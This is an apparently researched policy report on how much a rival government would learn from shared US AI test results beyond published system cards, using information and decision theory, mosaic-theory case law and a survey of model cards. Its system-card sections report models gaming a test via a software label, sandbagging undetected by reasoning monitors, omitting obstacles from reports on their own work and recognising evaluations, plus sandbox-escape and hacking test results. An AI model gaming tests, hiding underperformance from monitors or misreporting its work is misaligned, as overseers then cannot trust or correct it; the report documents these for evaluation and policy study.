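# How Much a Rival State Would Learn from Shared Government AI Test Results Beyond Published System Cards

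## What governments might share, and why a rival would want it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build them in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba build them in China. A model that can write software may also be able to help someone break into a computer network. Developers and governments therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into networks, aiding weapons development or evading human control.

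Developers publish many of their findings in a system card, a document released with a model that reports its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The US government also tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British government does so through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). METR, an independent research organisation, measures what models can do and reviews developers' risk reports.

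In 2026 the United States and China opened official talks on AI, and the American side has said it expects the two countries to exchange information on testing. If the talks ever extend to test results, each government would be giving a rival some facts about its own country's models. How much the rival gains depends on exactly what is shared and how much of it the rival could already read in system cards or find out by using the models.

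### One test, five things to share

In a common test of hacking ability, the tester sets up an isolated computer with a security flaw and hides a string of characters, the "flag", in a file that only an administrator can open. The model gets a command line, an instruction to find the flag and a limit on the number of steps it may take. If it returns the right string, it has broken in, so nobody has to judge the quality of its answer. The tester repeats the exercise, say twenty times, and reports the percentage of attempts that succeed. Six successes out of twenty would be a score of 30%.

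That number depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget that the tester uses to draw out the model's best performance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each try. If the tester allows five independent tries and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. (Real models often fail repeatedly for the same reason, so the true gain is usually smaller.) Both figures describe the same model on the same task, so anyone who receives one without the test conditions can misread it badly.

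"Sharing the results" of such a test could mean any of five things.

1. The test method. The tester explains how to build the exercise, which tools and limits to set and how to count a success. The rival can then run the test on its own models, and learns nothing directly about anyone else's.
2. A statement that a model crossed a threshold. The message is a plain yes or no: this model can, or can't, do the thing that calls for extra safeguards.
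3. Scores. The rival gets the 30% or the 83%, perhaps with the conditions of the test and a comparison with earlier models or human experts.
4. Transcripts, the step-by-step record of each run. They show every command the model typed, what came back, where it got stuck and how it recovered. If the model found a working attack, the attack is in the transcript.
5. Access to the model. The rival runs whatever tests it likes, either through a remote connection or, at the extreme, on its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make the model what it is.

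A reader can work out the scores from a full set of transcripts, and can tell from the scores whether the model crossed a known threshold, but can't work backward. A yes or no therefore reveals the least, and how much it reveals depends on how the threshold is defined. If the developer has published a precise definition, a rival told that the model crossed the threshold learns that it is above a known level, but if the definition is vague or secret, the rival learns mostly that someone is worried about the model.

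Methods are mostly harmless by comparison, but the term covers material of varying sensitivity. A description of how to run a break-in exercise gives away little. The exact prompts and software tools that raised a model's score from 30% to 60% would help anyone who wants to build a better hacking agent. A developer who obtains the exact tasks can train a model on them, after which the model's score is no longer a good measure of its ability.

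Access to a model raises a different kind of problem, because a rival can use the model's outputs to train its own. Developers call this distillation, and it is already a source of tension between the US and China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

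### What the two governments have agreed

The current round of diplomacy began with Donald Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 (Fudan University, 2026). Accounts differ on what the Beijing summit settled about AI. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) writes that the two countries agreed there to launch new talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. Lim and Kok's account fits later events better, since both governments announced the dialogue as new in September.

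On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, which might meet again in about two months. He said Washington had proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how the system would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so for now the subject is handled by officials who work mainly on tariffs.

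Acceptance came within the week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House published its account on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which nearly match apart from the name of the technology ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither text mentions testing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

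Bessent put testing on the public record on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Ahead of the next leaders' meeting, he said that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the remarks. This is the closest thing to a commitment so far, but it is a forecast, and only the US government made it. "Best practices" are methods, the first item on the list above, so a government could share them without disclosing how any model performed.

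Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent, back in Washington the next day, highlighted a different achievement, the leaders' agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent reported any agreement on test results, or said that the round of the dialogue due in November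 had taken place.

As of 5 December 2026, neither government had publicly committed to exchanging its test results. Their leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel may still reveal much the same information as test results. Lim and Kok recall that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident was reported in the news, but had it stayed secret, an official warning to Beijing would have revealed that an American company had agents capable of such an attack. Dangerous-capability evaluations are designed to produce this kind of information. It is unclear, though, whether either side would send such a warning. Direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US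 officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

### Why a rival would want the results

Chow reported in July that some former American officials think AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have probably seen that the talks could give them similar insight into American AI. Such information would be especially useful to China because, as Lim and Kok describe it, the country is slightly behind the United States at the cutting edge.

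*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, is the most careful treatment of what can leak in such talks. A "track II" is an unofficial dialogue between private citizens, usually academics, former officials or company staff. Guest and Williams separate two dangers. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. Capabilities disclosure is revealing how capable a country's or a developer's AI already is.

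Sharing a training technique can spread capabilities to a rival more directly than sharing a test result. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, since it makes a model easier to steer, but this also makes the model more useful, including to an army. A rival who learns the technique can build a better system. If the rival learns only that an American model solves 83% of a set of hacking exercises, it knows that this performance is possible and who has achieved it, but it gains no technique.

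Most of the five things a government might share fall mainly under either capabilities disclosure or proliferation. A threshold statement or a bare score is almost entirely disclosure. Transcripts are mostly disclosure but carry some proliferation, because they record working attack methods and, less obviously, how a successful agent works. Access allows both on a large scale. Test methods disclose little about any particular model and contribute to proliferation only to the extent that they include good elicitation techniques.

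Guest and Williams argue that a country can harm itself by disclosing its capabilities. Disclosure can help a rival plan its response. If one country is known to be superior in AI-enabled cyber defence, they suggest, others may invest in more sophisticated attacks or look for ways to compete without cyber operations. Disclosure can also expose weaknesses. They give the example of a finding that the AI systems in a country's critical infrastructure are not robust, which a rival could use to choose targets.

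The third argument concerns deterrence. A government that doesn't know what its adversary's AI can do has a reason to be careful, and removing that uncertainty may encourage it to take bolder hostile actions. This argument is less one-sided than the other two, because a rival that had overestimated its adversary may grow bolder when it learns the truth, but one that had underestimated it should become more cautious. A country with strong results might therefore want to show them, and Guest and Williams accept that deliberate disclosure of strategic capabilities has sometimes stabilized relations between states. But once a government makes a habit of sharing its strong results, other states start to take its silence as a sign of weak ones.

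Guest and Williams are unsure whether news of a rival's progress might also make everyone hurry and skimp on safety. They cite two formal models that disagree. In one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous. In a later one, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, it does so only when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of finishing first. Both models make the strong assumption that developers are coherent actors that maximise expected utility. Guest and Williams consider the national-security harms a stronger reason for concern.

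Guest and Williams's paper is about leaks and expressly sets aside information that governments choose to release. Its reasoning still applies to an official exchange, because an official who approves the release of a score may not foresee everything a rival could infer from it. The paper gives several examples of such inferences, none of which requires a score. If a participant mentions that a developer has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may infer that its models are getting close to posing it. If a delegation keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the other side may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that the delegation has seen something. A detailed account of how a developer audits its models could reveal facts about their architecture or training data. By this reasoning, even Bessent's exchange of best practices would leak a little, although Guest and Williams class the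 general subject as low-risk.

All three national-security harms also require that the rival did not already know the shared information. If the developer published the same score in its system card a month earlier, Beijing has had a month to plan around it, and an official copy adds at most some confidence that the score is accurate.

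## How to measure what a shared finding adds

The marginal intelligence value of a shared finding is how much it improves a rival's knowledge or decisions, given what the rival already knew. Information theory measures this value by how much uncertainty the finding removes, and decision theory measures it by how much better the rival can expect to do by acting on the finding. The two measures can differ sharply, because a government can learn a lot from a document without changing what it does.

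An invented case shows how both work. An American developer has built a new model, and a rival government wants to know whether it can reliably break into a well-defended company network. The rival puts the chance at 50% before the developer publishes anything, and at 95% after reading the system card. Later the US government offers the result of its own test, given only as "able" or "not able". The rival knows that this test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model can do it.

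### Uncertainty removed

The usual unit of uncertainty is the bit. A fair coin carries one bit of uncertainty before it lands and none afterwards. For a yes-or-no question, someone who gives "yes" a probability p has an uncertainty of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which comes to 1 bit at 50% and about 0.29 bits at 95%. The amount that a shared finding removes is the "conditional mutual information":

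I(X;S|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|S,P)

X is the unknown, here whether the model can break in. S is the shared finding. P is the public baseline, meaning what a rival can learn from published documents and from using or testing released models. The vertical bar means "given". The formula subtracts the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the rival also has the shared finding from its uncertainty with only the public baseline.

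Without the system card, the rival starts with a 50% estimate that the model is able to do the task. An "able" result raises that estimate to 90%, and a "not able" result lowers it to 10%. Either result reduces the rival's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits.

With the card, the rival starts at 95% and expects an "able" result 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), which would raise its estimate to 99.4%. The other 14% of the time, the result is "not able". The rival's estimate then falls to 0.095 ÷ 0.14, or 68%, and its uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 0.91. A single surprising result can raise uncertainty, even though results never raise it on average. Here the average uncertainty left after the test is 0.17 bits, so the test adds 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of what it would add without the card.

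(Strictly, the formula also averages over everything the developer might have published. If the card could equally well have pushed the rival down to 5%, the sums are a mirror image and the answer is still 0.12.)

Any measure of what a shared finding adds applies only to a specific question. For example, a rival may be 95% sure that a model has an ability but have no idea when the model acquired it. A dated test result could then add little to the rival's knowledge of whether the model has the ability, but a lot to its knowledge of when the model acquired it.

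### What the rival would do differently

Ronald Howard, a professor at Stanford, worked out the standard theory of what information is worth to a decision-maker in 1966. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* explains it with an umbrella. On a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, going out unprotected has an expected damage of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, say, it is worth buying. A perfect forecast would let the suit's owner buy one only on wet days, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18. A forecast that only moved the chance of rain to 5% or 15% would be worth nothing, because the expected damage would be $25 or $75, still more than the price of the umbrella.

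Decision value applies this to the rival. It is how much better the rival's expected outcome becomes because a finding changes what it does:

V = E[max E(u|S,P)] − max E(u|P)

Here u is how well things turn out for the rival, E is an average weighted by probability, and "max" means that the rival picks the action with the highest average u. The first term is how well the rival can expect to do if it chooses after seeing S, and the second is how well it can expect to do if it chooses without S.

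Suppose the rival is deciding whether to start an expensive programme to harden its own networks. It loses 100 points for a wrong choice in either direction and nothing for a right one, so it starts the programme if it thinks the ability more likely than not to exist. If it puts the chance at 50%, it can only guess, and expects to lose 50 points. If it follows the test, it will be wrong a tenth of the time and expects to lose 10 points, so the test is worth 40 points.

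After reading the card, the rival would start the programme, with an expected loss of 5 points. An "able" result gives it no reason to stop, and a "not able" result only lowers its estimate to 68%, which is still above the 50% threshold. The test removes 0.12 bits of uncertainty, but its decision value is zero because the rival starts the programme whatever the result. A single test would have to be right more than 95% of the time for a "not able" result to change the rival's decision.

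That zero depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. If the penalty is 80 points for a needless programme and 20 for a missed danger, the rival acts only when its estimate is above 80%. It would then drop the programme after a "not able" result, and the same test would be worth 1.7 points. For a rival that starts at 95%, the test has some decision value whenever the threshold for acting lies between 68% and 99.4%.

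Intelligence agencies have used this kind of reasoning on real targets. In *A Value for Information*, a Cold War article that the CIA later declassified, Oldham simulated nuclear wars in which the American planner assigned weapons using an estimate that was wrong by a chosen amount. The value of correcting the error was the difference between the resulting damage to the United States and the damage under a correct estimate. With the forces expected for 1970, locating Soviet missile sites more precisely than about 1,500 feet brought no gain. When Oldham instead assumed much smaller American warheads, far more accurate delivery and much more heavily hardened Soviet sites, greater precision remained useful down to about 300 feet.

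A finding that is useless to a rival today may become useful when the rival's options change. Oldham also suggested expressing the value in dollars, as the price of the extra weapons that would have reduced the damage by the same amount. For AI, this would be the amount a rival would have to spend on its own research or defences to do equally well without the finding. Both versions require a good model of the other side's choices, and Oldham had the advantage of studying his own government's choices.

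### Ranking findings when the rival's plans are unknown

A government deciding what to share rarely knows the rival's threshold for acting, but it can still say that some findings reveal more than others. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell adopted a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one source is more informative than another if, in every possible decision, a person can achieve with the first anything they could achieve with the second.

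Nobody could check every possible decision, so Blackwell gave a condition that is easier to test. If someone with the output of source A could perfectly imitate source B, using randomness if necessary but without knowing the truth, then A is at least as useful as B to everyone, whatever their goals or plans. Full transcripts of a test meet this condition relative to its scores, so a government can tell that the transcripts reveal at least as much as the scores without knowing a rival's plans.

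*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when the truth can take only two forms, as in the break-in example, comparing tests comes down to two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A test with fewer of both is better for every user. If one test has fewer false alarms and the other fewer misses, there may be no general ranking, and which is better depends on which mistake the user minds more.

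The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) points out that Blackwell's ordering ranks sources by the accuracy of the beliefs they produce as well as by their use in decisions. A source that ranks above another removes at least as many bits of uncertainty and has at least as much decision value. But the ordering doesn't measure how much more it adds, and many pairs of findings can't be ranked.

### When the public record makes a finding worth more

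In the example so far, the system card already provides most of what a rival would learn from the test, because both offer the same kind of evidence about the same question. Often, the more developers publish, the less a government reveals by sharing its own results, but there are exceptions.

Suppose the rival starts at 50% again but has a vaguer card, in which the developer reports only that the model solved 83% of a set of break-in exercises. As in the hacking test described earlier, that score could come from a strong model given one try at each exercise or from a much weaker model given five tries, each with a 30% chance of success. If the rival considers the two models equally likely and the two test settings equally likely, its estimate stays at 50%.

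Now a government shares a note of the test settings, which allowed one try per exercise. A rival that has read the card can rule out the weaker model and so gains a full bit (ignoring luck in a finite number of exercises), while a rival that hasn't read it learns nothing about the model's ability. The published score has made the note more valuable. An encrypted message and its key are related in the same way, since each is useless without the other.

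In the notation above, I(X;S|P) can be larger than I(X;S), which means that a finding can be worth more to someone who has the public record than to someone who doesn't. Blackwell's work helps show when to expect this. He proved that if source A is more informative than source B, then A plus a third source C is more informative than B plus C, provided that C is independent of both. That result doesn't cover a test's settings and its score, because the score depends on the settings. A finding that explains how a published number was produced therefore calls for more caution than a second measurement of the same thing.

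Decision value can also jump like this when the findings are of the same kind. The rival at 95% would ignore one "not able" result, but two such results, from tests whose errors are independent, would bring it down to 19% and lead it to cancel its programme. The pair has a decision value of about 3 points, although each test alone has a value of zero. An official who checks and approves findings one at a time could therefore approve a package that changes the rival's decision, even though no single finding would.

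A rival's baseline also includes what it has learned covertly. An official copy of a score adds nothing if the rival has already stolen that score, while the test settings become more useful if it has stolen a set of scores without them. The sharing government can't see what the rival has stolen, so it doesn't know whether an estimate of a finding's value based on the published record is too high or too low.

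### The mosaic argument in secrecy law

Pieces of information can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone, which intelligence officers call the mosaic effect. American government lawyers have used this idea for half a century to justify keeping harmless-looking facts secret. Their record shows that the idea has merit but is easily applied too broadly.

The best-known statement comes from Robb (1978), in *Halkin v. Helms*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War were suing over the National Security Agency's interception of their international messages. They argued that the agency could at least say whether it had intercepted their messages. Judge Robb called the argument naive. A foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could see whose messages the agency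 had intercepted and whose it had missed, and work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. Robb wrote that intelligence work was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to a cloak-and-dagger affair. He quoted a 1972 ruling that the importance of one item may depend on knowing many others, and that judges are poorly placed to know them.

The FBI examined the idea in a test it called Operation Mosaic. Its director, William Webster, described the test in a 1982 article, which Senior Circuit Judge Williams recalled in a later case.

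After the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies began to use the mosaic theory more aggressively. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of it in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. In his abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he accepts that the theory is "essentially valid". He objects that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong, and that this invited abuse. In an interview that year, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he said the reasoning had "a kind of limitless character". The theory can apply to almost any fact, because almost any fact might become dangerous when combined with another.

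His leading example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which an appeals court let the government close a whole class of deportation hearings to the press without looking at individual cases. According to Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*, the court reasoned that facts disclosed at a hearing might help terrorists change their habits, while missing facts might show them what investigators had failed to discover. This reasoning would apply to any hearing, so none could be safely opened.

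Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which a court had rejected the argument. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of a power to search property without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could use the figures to adjust their behaviour. The judge examined that claim independently, found it too weak and ordered the government to release the figures.

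Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, treats the theory as uncontroversial as a description of the world but problematic when officials use it to justify withholding particular information. Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, suggests that courts have not been good at telling strong secrecy claims from weak ones, which would include claims based on the mosaic theory. In the cases Perlin studied, courts upheld the government's national-security claims 76.2% of the time even when its submissions fell below the required standard, and the quality of a submission made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. Perlin proposes requiring agencies to report probabilities.

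That remedy fits the measures above, because calculating I(X;S|P) requires specifying X and P. Robb's reasoning in *Halkin* specifies both. The unknown was which circuits the agency monitored, and the other pieces were the foreign government's own records of whom it had written to. An objection to sharing test settings also meets the requirement if the objector can point to a published score that the settings would explain. "A rival might combine this with something" does not, because it specifies neither the unknown nor the other piece. The requirement is a little unfair to honest officials, who may be right to worry that the rival has stolen a piece they can't identify. But they can still estimate the probability that such a piece exists, and others can then dispute that estimate.

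Pozen argued to the courts that people always combine what they hear with what they already know, so every secrecy case is a mosaic case and none deserves special treatment for being called one.

### Official confirmation and a distrusted sharer

The rival in the example reached 95% because it believed the system card. A real rival might doubt the card, since developers have commercial reasons to make their models sound impressive. If those doubts left it at 70% after reading the card, it would still learn a lot from a government test that repeated the published claim, provided the test's errors were independent of the developer's.

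| How the rival treats the card | Starting belief | After "able" | After "not able" | Bits removed | Decision value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not read it | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 | 40 |
| Doubts it | 70% | 95% | 21% | 0.46 | 20 |
| Believes it | 95% | 99% | 68% | 0.12 | 0 |

An official test result that matches what the developer has already published can still have most of the value it would have had if the developer had published nothing. A government that only passed on the developer's own figures would add less, because it could only vouch that they are genuine.

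American law treats official confirmation as different from rumour. *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. William Colby* (1975), a Fourth Circuit case about a former CIA agent's book, distinguished a reporter's guess from an official statement by someone in a position to know. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a former CIA detainee, wanted evidence from two CIA contractors about a detention site in Poland for Polish prosecutors to use. Press reports and foreign courts had already discussed the site, and a lower court had ruled that a fact must be secret to be a state secret. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that confirmation by an insider is "different in kind" from press speculation because it leaves virtually no doubt. In a part of the opinion that did not command a majority, Justice Breyer added that official confirmation may also reveal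 that the public story is incomplete, or a cover story.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because the Court was mainly concerned about harm to the CIA's relations with foreign intelligence services, which cooperate on the understanding that it will keep quiet. A developer that lets a government test an unreleased model may expect similar discretion, so confirming a result to a rival could make the developer less willing to cooperate, even if the rival learned nothing.

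The bigger difference is trust. The contractors would have been answering a subpoena against the wishes of the CIA, their former employer, so nobody would have suspected them of lying to Poland about a CIA prison. But when a government volunteers a test result to a rival, the rival has to consider the government's motive for sharing it.

Blackwell's condition shows how to discount a result that the rival doesn't fully trust. If the rival thinks the sharer sometimes replaces the true result with a random one, the message is a scrambled copy of the test and can never be more useful than the original. Suppose the rival puts the chance of "able" at 70% and believes there is an even chance that the sharer tossed a coin instead of reporting the true result. To the rival, a test that is right 90% of the time becomes a message that is right only 70% of the time, and the uncertainty it removes falls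 from 0.46 bits to 0.10. A "not able" message would lower the rival's estimate to exactly 50%, where acting and not acting look equally good, so the decision value falls from 20 points to zero.

Governments that deceive rivals usually lie to look stronger or weaker than they are, rather than at random. If the rival suspects that the sharer wants to look strong, and believes there is an even chance that it would announce "able" regardless of the test, then hearing "able" raises the rival's estimate from 70% to only 80%. Hearing "not able" lowers it to 21%, the same as if the rival fully trusted the sharer, because a government trying to look strong would never falsely announce "not able". If the rival instead suspects that the sharer wants to hide its strength, it fully believes "able" and discounts "not able".

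## What the public record already tells a rival

Before GPT-6 Astra came out, a rival government could learn from OpenAI's website that the model might be able to break into well-defended systems by itself. While the model was still in testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top tier of its safety scale. In another post before the release, OpenAI promised that the system card would describe its tests in more detail. The card came out with the model on 3 September 2026 and confirmed the rating.

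OpenAI also publishes its definition of Critical. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Beijing therefore already has a yes-or-no statement about the model's most worrying ability and the definition behind it.

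### What the system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains far more than the rating. One of its hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed code, a short description of the bug and the programmers' fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because the model could have read about these flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

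OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ends. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

The card gives results on several other tests, including three in biology for which OpenAI set a numerical threshold.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's threshold |
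|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a program does without its source code (best of four tries) | 99.2% | 68.7% | none |
| Breaking out of software like that used inside OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | none |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein's function | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which mammals' cells a bat coronavirus can enter | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | not given | 9.40 |

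Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold for Critical biological ability on all three biology tests. The tests use unpublished laboratory data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI based the thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that they are hard to set. A rival therefore learns how far Astra fell short of the thresholds, but not whether a model that reached them would be dangerous.

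OpenAI also describes a flawed biology test. The model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that only one would bind from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". The final model scored zero on the test, and OpenAI has retired it.

Developers often print outside testers' findings in their cards too. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score recorded to date by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in one suite of the company's own hacking tests, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the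 top category, "Elite".

OpenAI's system cards list many of the test settings next to the scores, such as the number of attempts, the tools available and whether the model could use the internet. A government that later shared those settings would mostly be repeating published information.

On autonomy, the main question is whether people can control a model while it works alone. OpenAI ran Astra through more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. When testers told the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected by software that reads its written reasoning. The system card's table of contents lists two sets of findings from UK AISI, one on the model's behaviour and one on how well people can monitor it, so OpenAI has already published some of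 a government's test results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the same fields for the next model and has a separate chapter on AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both versions of GPT-6.2 are rated Critical for cyber and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI also reports several regressions. Both versions were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes any test score, including a government's, harder to interpret.

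Anthropic releases its top model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released their successors in November with a new card. The *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores for robotics, office work and paid freelance projects, and refers readers to the new card for the methods. Most of the scores come from tests with the safeguards on, so they measure the product customers get, which may be less capable than the underlying model.

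Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards. Its thresholds come from its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, also tracks whether a model can act stealthily and understand its own situation. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google disclosed that this model, since overtaken by Gemini 4, had reached an early-warning threshold for cyber but not the critical level. That places the model's cyber ability between two levels, which is more informative than a single yes or no.

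### What the cards leave out

The cards disclose very little about how the developers built their models. OpenAI's few short paragraphs on data and training say that the company used diverse datasets, filtered out some personal information and taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward). They don't give the model's size, the amount of data or the computing power used. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of Anthropic's June release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

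The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, found the same pattern across the industry. In its 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues reported an average score of about 40, down from 58 the year before. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. (The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall is not a like-for-like comparison.)

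OpenAI also says that it restricted Astra's use inside the company before making it more widely available to staff, but it gives no dates. Other organisations sometimes supply them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that its team got access to the model on 26 October, so a testable version existed at least 22 days before the public release. The report also says that an early version, with one layer of safeguards turned off, rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI fixed this fault before launch.

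Developers also hold back details that would help an attacker. OpenAI has not named the programs that Astra broke out of, because their makers are still fixing almost all of the flaws.

Comparing companies' models is difficult because developers choose different tests and change them often. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores directly even between its own cards. It also corrected some of Astra's published health scores less than three weeks after release because of a mistake in the test setup. A government that ran the same tests on every company's models could provide a common scale, which the cards lack.

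State laws fill few of these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They don't have to publish full results, and they may redact trade secrets and material that bears on national security. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only to a state office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it adds annual independent audits from 2028. The detailed scores in today's system cards remain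 largely voluntary, so a developer could stop publishing them.

### A government test that anyone can read

The British government also publishes test results for American models. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes how three OpenAI models did on the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated network that a model has to attack on its own. The institute released a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the same day.

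Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It took five months to design, build and secure. The institute had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges but not in this one, so the model had to discover its own way in.

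GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different prompts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

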